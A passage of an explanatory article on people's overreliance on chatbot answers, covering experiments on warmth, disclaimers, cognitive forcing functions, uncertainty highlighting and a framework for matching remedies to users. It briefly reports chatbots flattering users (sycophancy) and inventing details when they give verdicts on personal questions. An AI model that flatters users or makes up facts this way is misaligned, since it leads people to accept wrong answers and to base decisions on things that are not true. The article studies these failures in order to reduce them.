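Trusting people did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and suspicious people did the reverse. Neither attitude helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Only knowledge of AI was linked to better answers when the chatbot was wrong without clearly worse answers when it was right, though people rated this knowledge themselves. Yazan and colleagues conclude that consulting other AI tools predicts accuracy, but the benefit appeared mainly when the first chatbot was right.

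Web searches may still be useful. The researchers chose questions for which search results are confusing, such as which country has the most forest per person, and took the wrong options from misleading results. Every group could also search the web, so the researchers could show that overreliance persists when search is available, but not whether search reduces it.

The researchers also made half the chatbots warm, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer. The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree in general. A cooler tone might therefore lower reliance on both right and wrong answers.

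### Slowing people down

If people rarely check answers on their own, designers can make them stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. With AI, a *cognitive forcing function* might delay the advice, require people to answer first, or ask them why the advice could be wrong. Jaidka and Cai cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the forcing functions less and tended to find the most effective ones the most frustrating.

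A drop in overreliance leaves open what happens to right answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans the jars held. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group got the ordinary advice, and the other three got it in one of these forms:

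- with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- with the reasoning but without the final answer, which people had to work out

The logic questions gave these results for cases in which people had disagreed with the advice at first.

| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
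| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

All three changes helped people resist wrong advice. Highlighting and withholding the answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow correct advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good reliance to bad.

Surprisingly, a fixed warning did best, even though it was the same for right and wrong advice and participants weren't supposed to look anything up. The result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times. For each remedy, they tested it once on the logic questions and at three cut-offs on the jars. If no remedy worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap, but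 a single result just under the usual threshold is weak evidence. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had no clear effect on medical advice. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

The highlighting marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger colour below 37%. But a word can have a low probability because another would do equally well, as with "about" and "roughly", even when there is little uncertainty about the fact.

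Whether highlighting helps overall depends on r, the share of disagreements in which the chatbot is right. Compared with ordinary advice, highlighting loses 0.14 × r good switches and prevents 0.18 × (1 − r) bad ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, we estimate that highlighting does more harm than good when r is above 56%. A current chatbot can easily exceed that when answering someone who knows little about the subject. For drug doses, where following a wrong answer could be far worse than ignoring a right one, highlighting may still be worthwhile.

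With the jars, people who had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves often ignored the advice completely. They moved towards good advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the ordinary version, and resisted bad advice 43% of the time, compared with 15%.

The experiment doesn't test the two best-known kinds of friction, which are delays and having people answer first. It included no delays. Because everyone answered first, it can't show whether doing so helps, and its results may not apply to people who ask a chatbot before they have thought about a question.

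### Training the model

Training a model to make fewer mistakes has an advantage over changing how its answers are displayed, because people follow fewer wrong answers without having to detect them. The fall in wrong answers on the AA-Omniscience leaderboards is therefore more encouraging than any result from the display experiments. But abstentions hardly rose, so grading that penalises wrong answers is still needed for questions a model can't answer.

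Reducing sycophancy might lower user approval somewhat, since people in the *Science* experiments preferred flattering replies to critical ones. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't welcome extra flattery, so companies may be able to remove a little with almost no loss of approval. A chatbot that regularly told people they were in the wrong would probably lose users, and it would often be mistaken.

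Sycophancy may also affect what people ask. In their study of oracle questions, Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a longer-term experiment with sycophantic AI. Those who had used sycophantic or biased models asked for more verdicts on personal matters. In a separate experiment with 520 people, those who saw AI as warmer also asked for more verdicts. If agreeable answers lead people to ask for more verdicts, making models less agreeable could also reduce these requests.

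### Questions instead of verdicts

Cheng, Lam and colleagues want chatbots to give fewer definitive answers to personal questions. They note that language models rarely ask for clarification where a person would, and tend to fill in missing details and commit to an answer. When the nurse asks whether her manager was unfair, a chatbot could say that it has heard only her side, ask how the hospital filled the post, and suggest a few innocent reasons for a cancelled meeting. If she asks whether to resign, it could describe her options and ask what she would miss.

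Such a reply invents fewer facts about the manager and leaves the decision with her. No study described here has followed people to see whether they then make better decisions. The nearest evidence is about learning. Jaidka and Cai describe an analysis of 397 conversations about politics, which found that detailed explanations increased people's knowledge only by getting them to engage with the material. Longer conversations helped only people who were already more reflective and motivated. Questions may therefore help most with people who would have thought carefully anyway.

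Asking questions or listing options could also make some people worse off. Cheng, Lam and colleagues warn that a chatbot that will discuss a problem indefinitely may encourage rumination, and one that kept asking questions could have this effect. A person describing chest pain or a violent partner needs a clear recommendation. A list of options can also be ungrounded, for example if it includes applying to a nearby hospital that isn't hiring.

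Researchers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning people to get either verdicts or questions from a chatbot. Some weeks later, they could ask what each person decided and why, and which of the reasons depended on something the chatbot had made up.

### Matching the remedy to the user

A link helps only users who open it and can understand the page. Jaidka and Cai build their framework on this point, dividing users by their ability and their motivation to check an answer.

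People who are able and willing to check a chatbot's answers mainly need quick ways to do it. Those who could check but don't bother are prone to complacency, especially when they are in a hurry. Those who want to check but don't know how may trust a poor check or give up on chatbots altogether. People who neither know how to check nor want to can judge an answer only by how fluent it is. The same person can move between these groups. For example, a nurse could check a drug dose but might not bother after a night shift, and she might care about the local job market without knowing how to judge a claim about it.

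Jaidka and Cai recommend combining several layers of remedies, because each remedy misses some people. In the first layer, sources and signs of uncertainty would always be available. In the second, the chatbot would prompt the user to check its answers, but only when the question was high-stakes and the user had been accepting answers without checking. It might first point out an uncertain claim, then ask which claim the user wants to verify. The user could skip any step, and the prompts would stop as soon as the user checked something. Teaching people how chatbots work would form a third, slower layer.

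The article makes eight predictions and reports no tests of them. None of the experiments above compared a remedy across the four groups of users, but a few are somewhat relevant to the predictions.

| Prediction | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources and similar aids help motivated users and do little for others | People who opened links were more accurate, but they chose to open them |
| 2. For unmotivated users, built-in prompts to check work better than such aids | – |
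| 3. Delays and adaptive friction help most when users are able but unmotivated, especially under time pressure | – |
| 4. Guided dialogue helps most when users are motivated but less able | – |
| 5. Signals that other users checked help less able users most | Messages about social norms had no significant effect in a contest between interventions on social media |
| 6. Too much friction drives away users whose trust is already well placed | All three of Bo's remedies lowered ratings of helpfulness, but the researchers didn't sort users by how well placed their trust was |
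| 7. Mixing layers works better than doubling one | – |
| 8. Distrustful users need answers they can verify, and friction makes them worse | – |

Testing them would also require a better measure. Jaidka and Cai score users by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence, so zero is ideal. Like the calibration error, this score can be perfect for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Jaidka and Cai recognise this weakness and recommend also measuring whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

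The framework also depends on recognising when the stakes are high. The man who replaced his salt with bromide apparently asked what looked like a chemistry question, so a system that added friction only to medical questions might have answered it without any.

Companies also have little reason to slow their users down, and measuring how often people check answers means monitoring them. Jaidka and Cai therefore look to regulators and large buyers such as hospitals and schools. Requiring companies to tell people they are talking to a machine would not be enough, because in the *Science* experiments a reply had just as much influence when people believed an AI had written it.

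### What a reader can do

The best-supported habit is to open a source when the chatbot's answer matters and look for the sentence that supports it. Many people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, so it isn't enough to check that the page exists or covers the right subject. A chatbot answer that contradicts itself is a reason to look elsewhere.

Arguing with the chatbot is a poor substitute for checking its answer independently. Liu and colleagues quote a participant who disagreed with a chatbot during a quiz: "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." A second AI tool is a little more independent, but there is only weak evidence that using one helps people reject a wrong answer.

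It makes sense to save suspicion for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences, and for subjects chatbots have little information about, such as recent local facts or another person's motives. Being suspicious of everything doesn't help much, because people then reject right answers along with wrong ones.

Writing down an answer before asking the chatbot may also help. In experiments this reduced overreliance, though it is less clear whether people still followed the advice when it was right. It can also help with personal decisions. If the nurse notes beforehand how sure she is that her manager meant to slight her, and is surer afterwards, she can ask herself which new fact made the difference.
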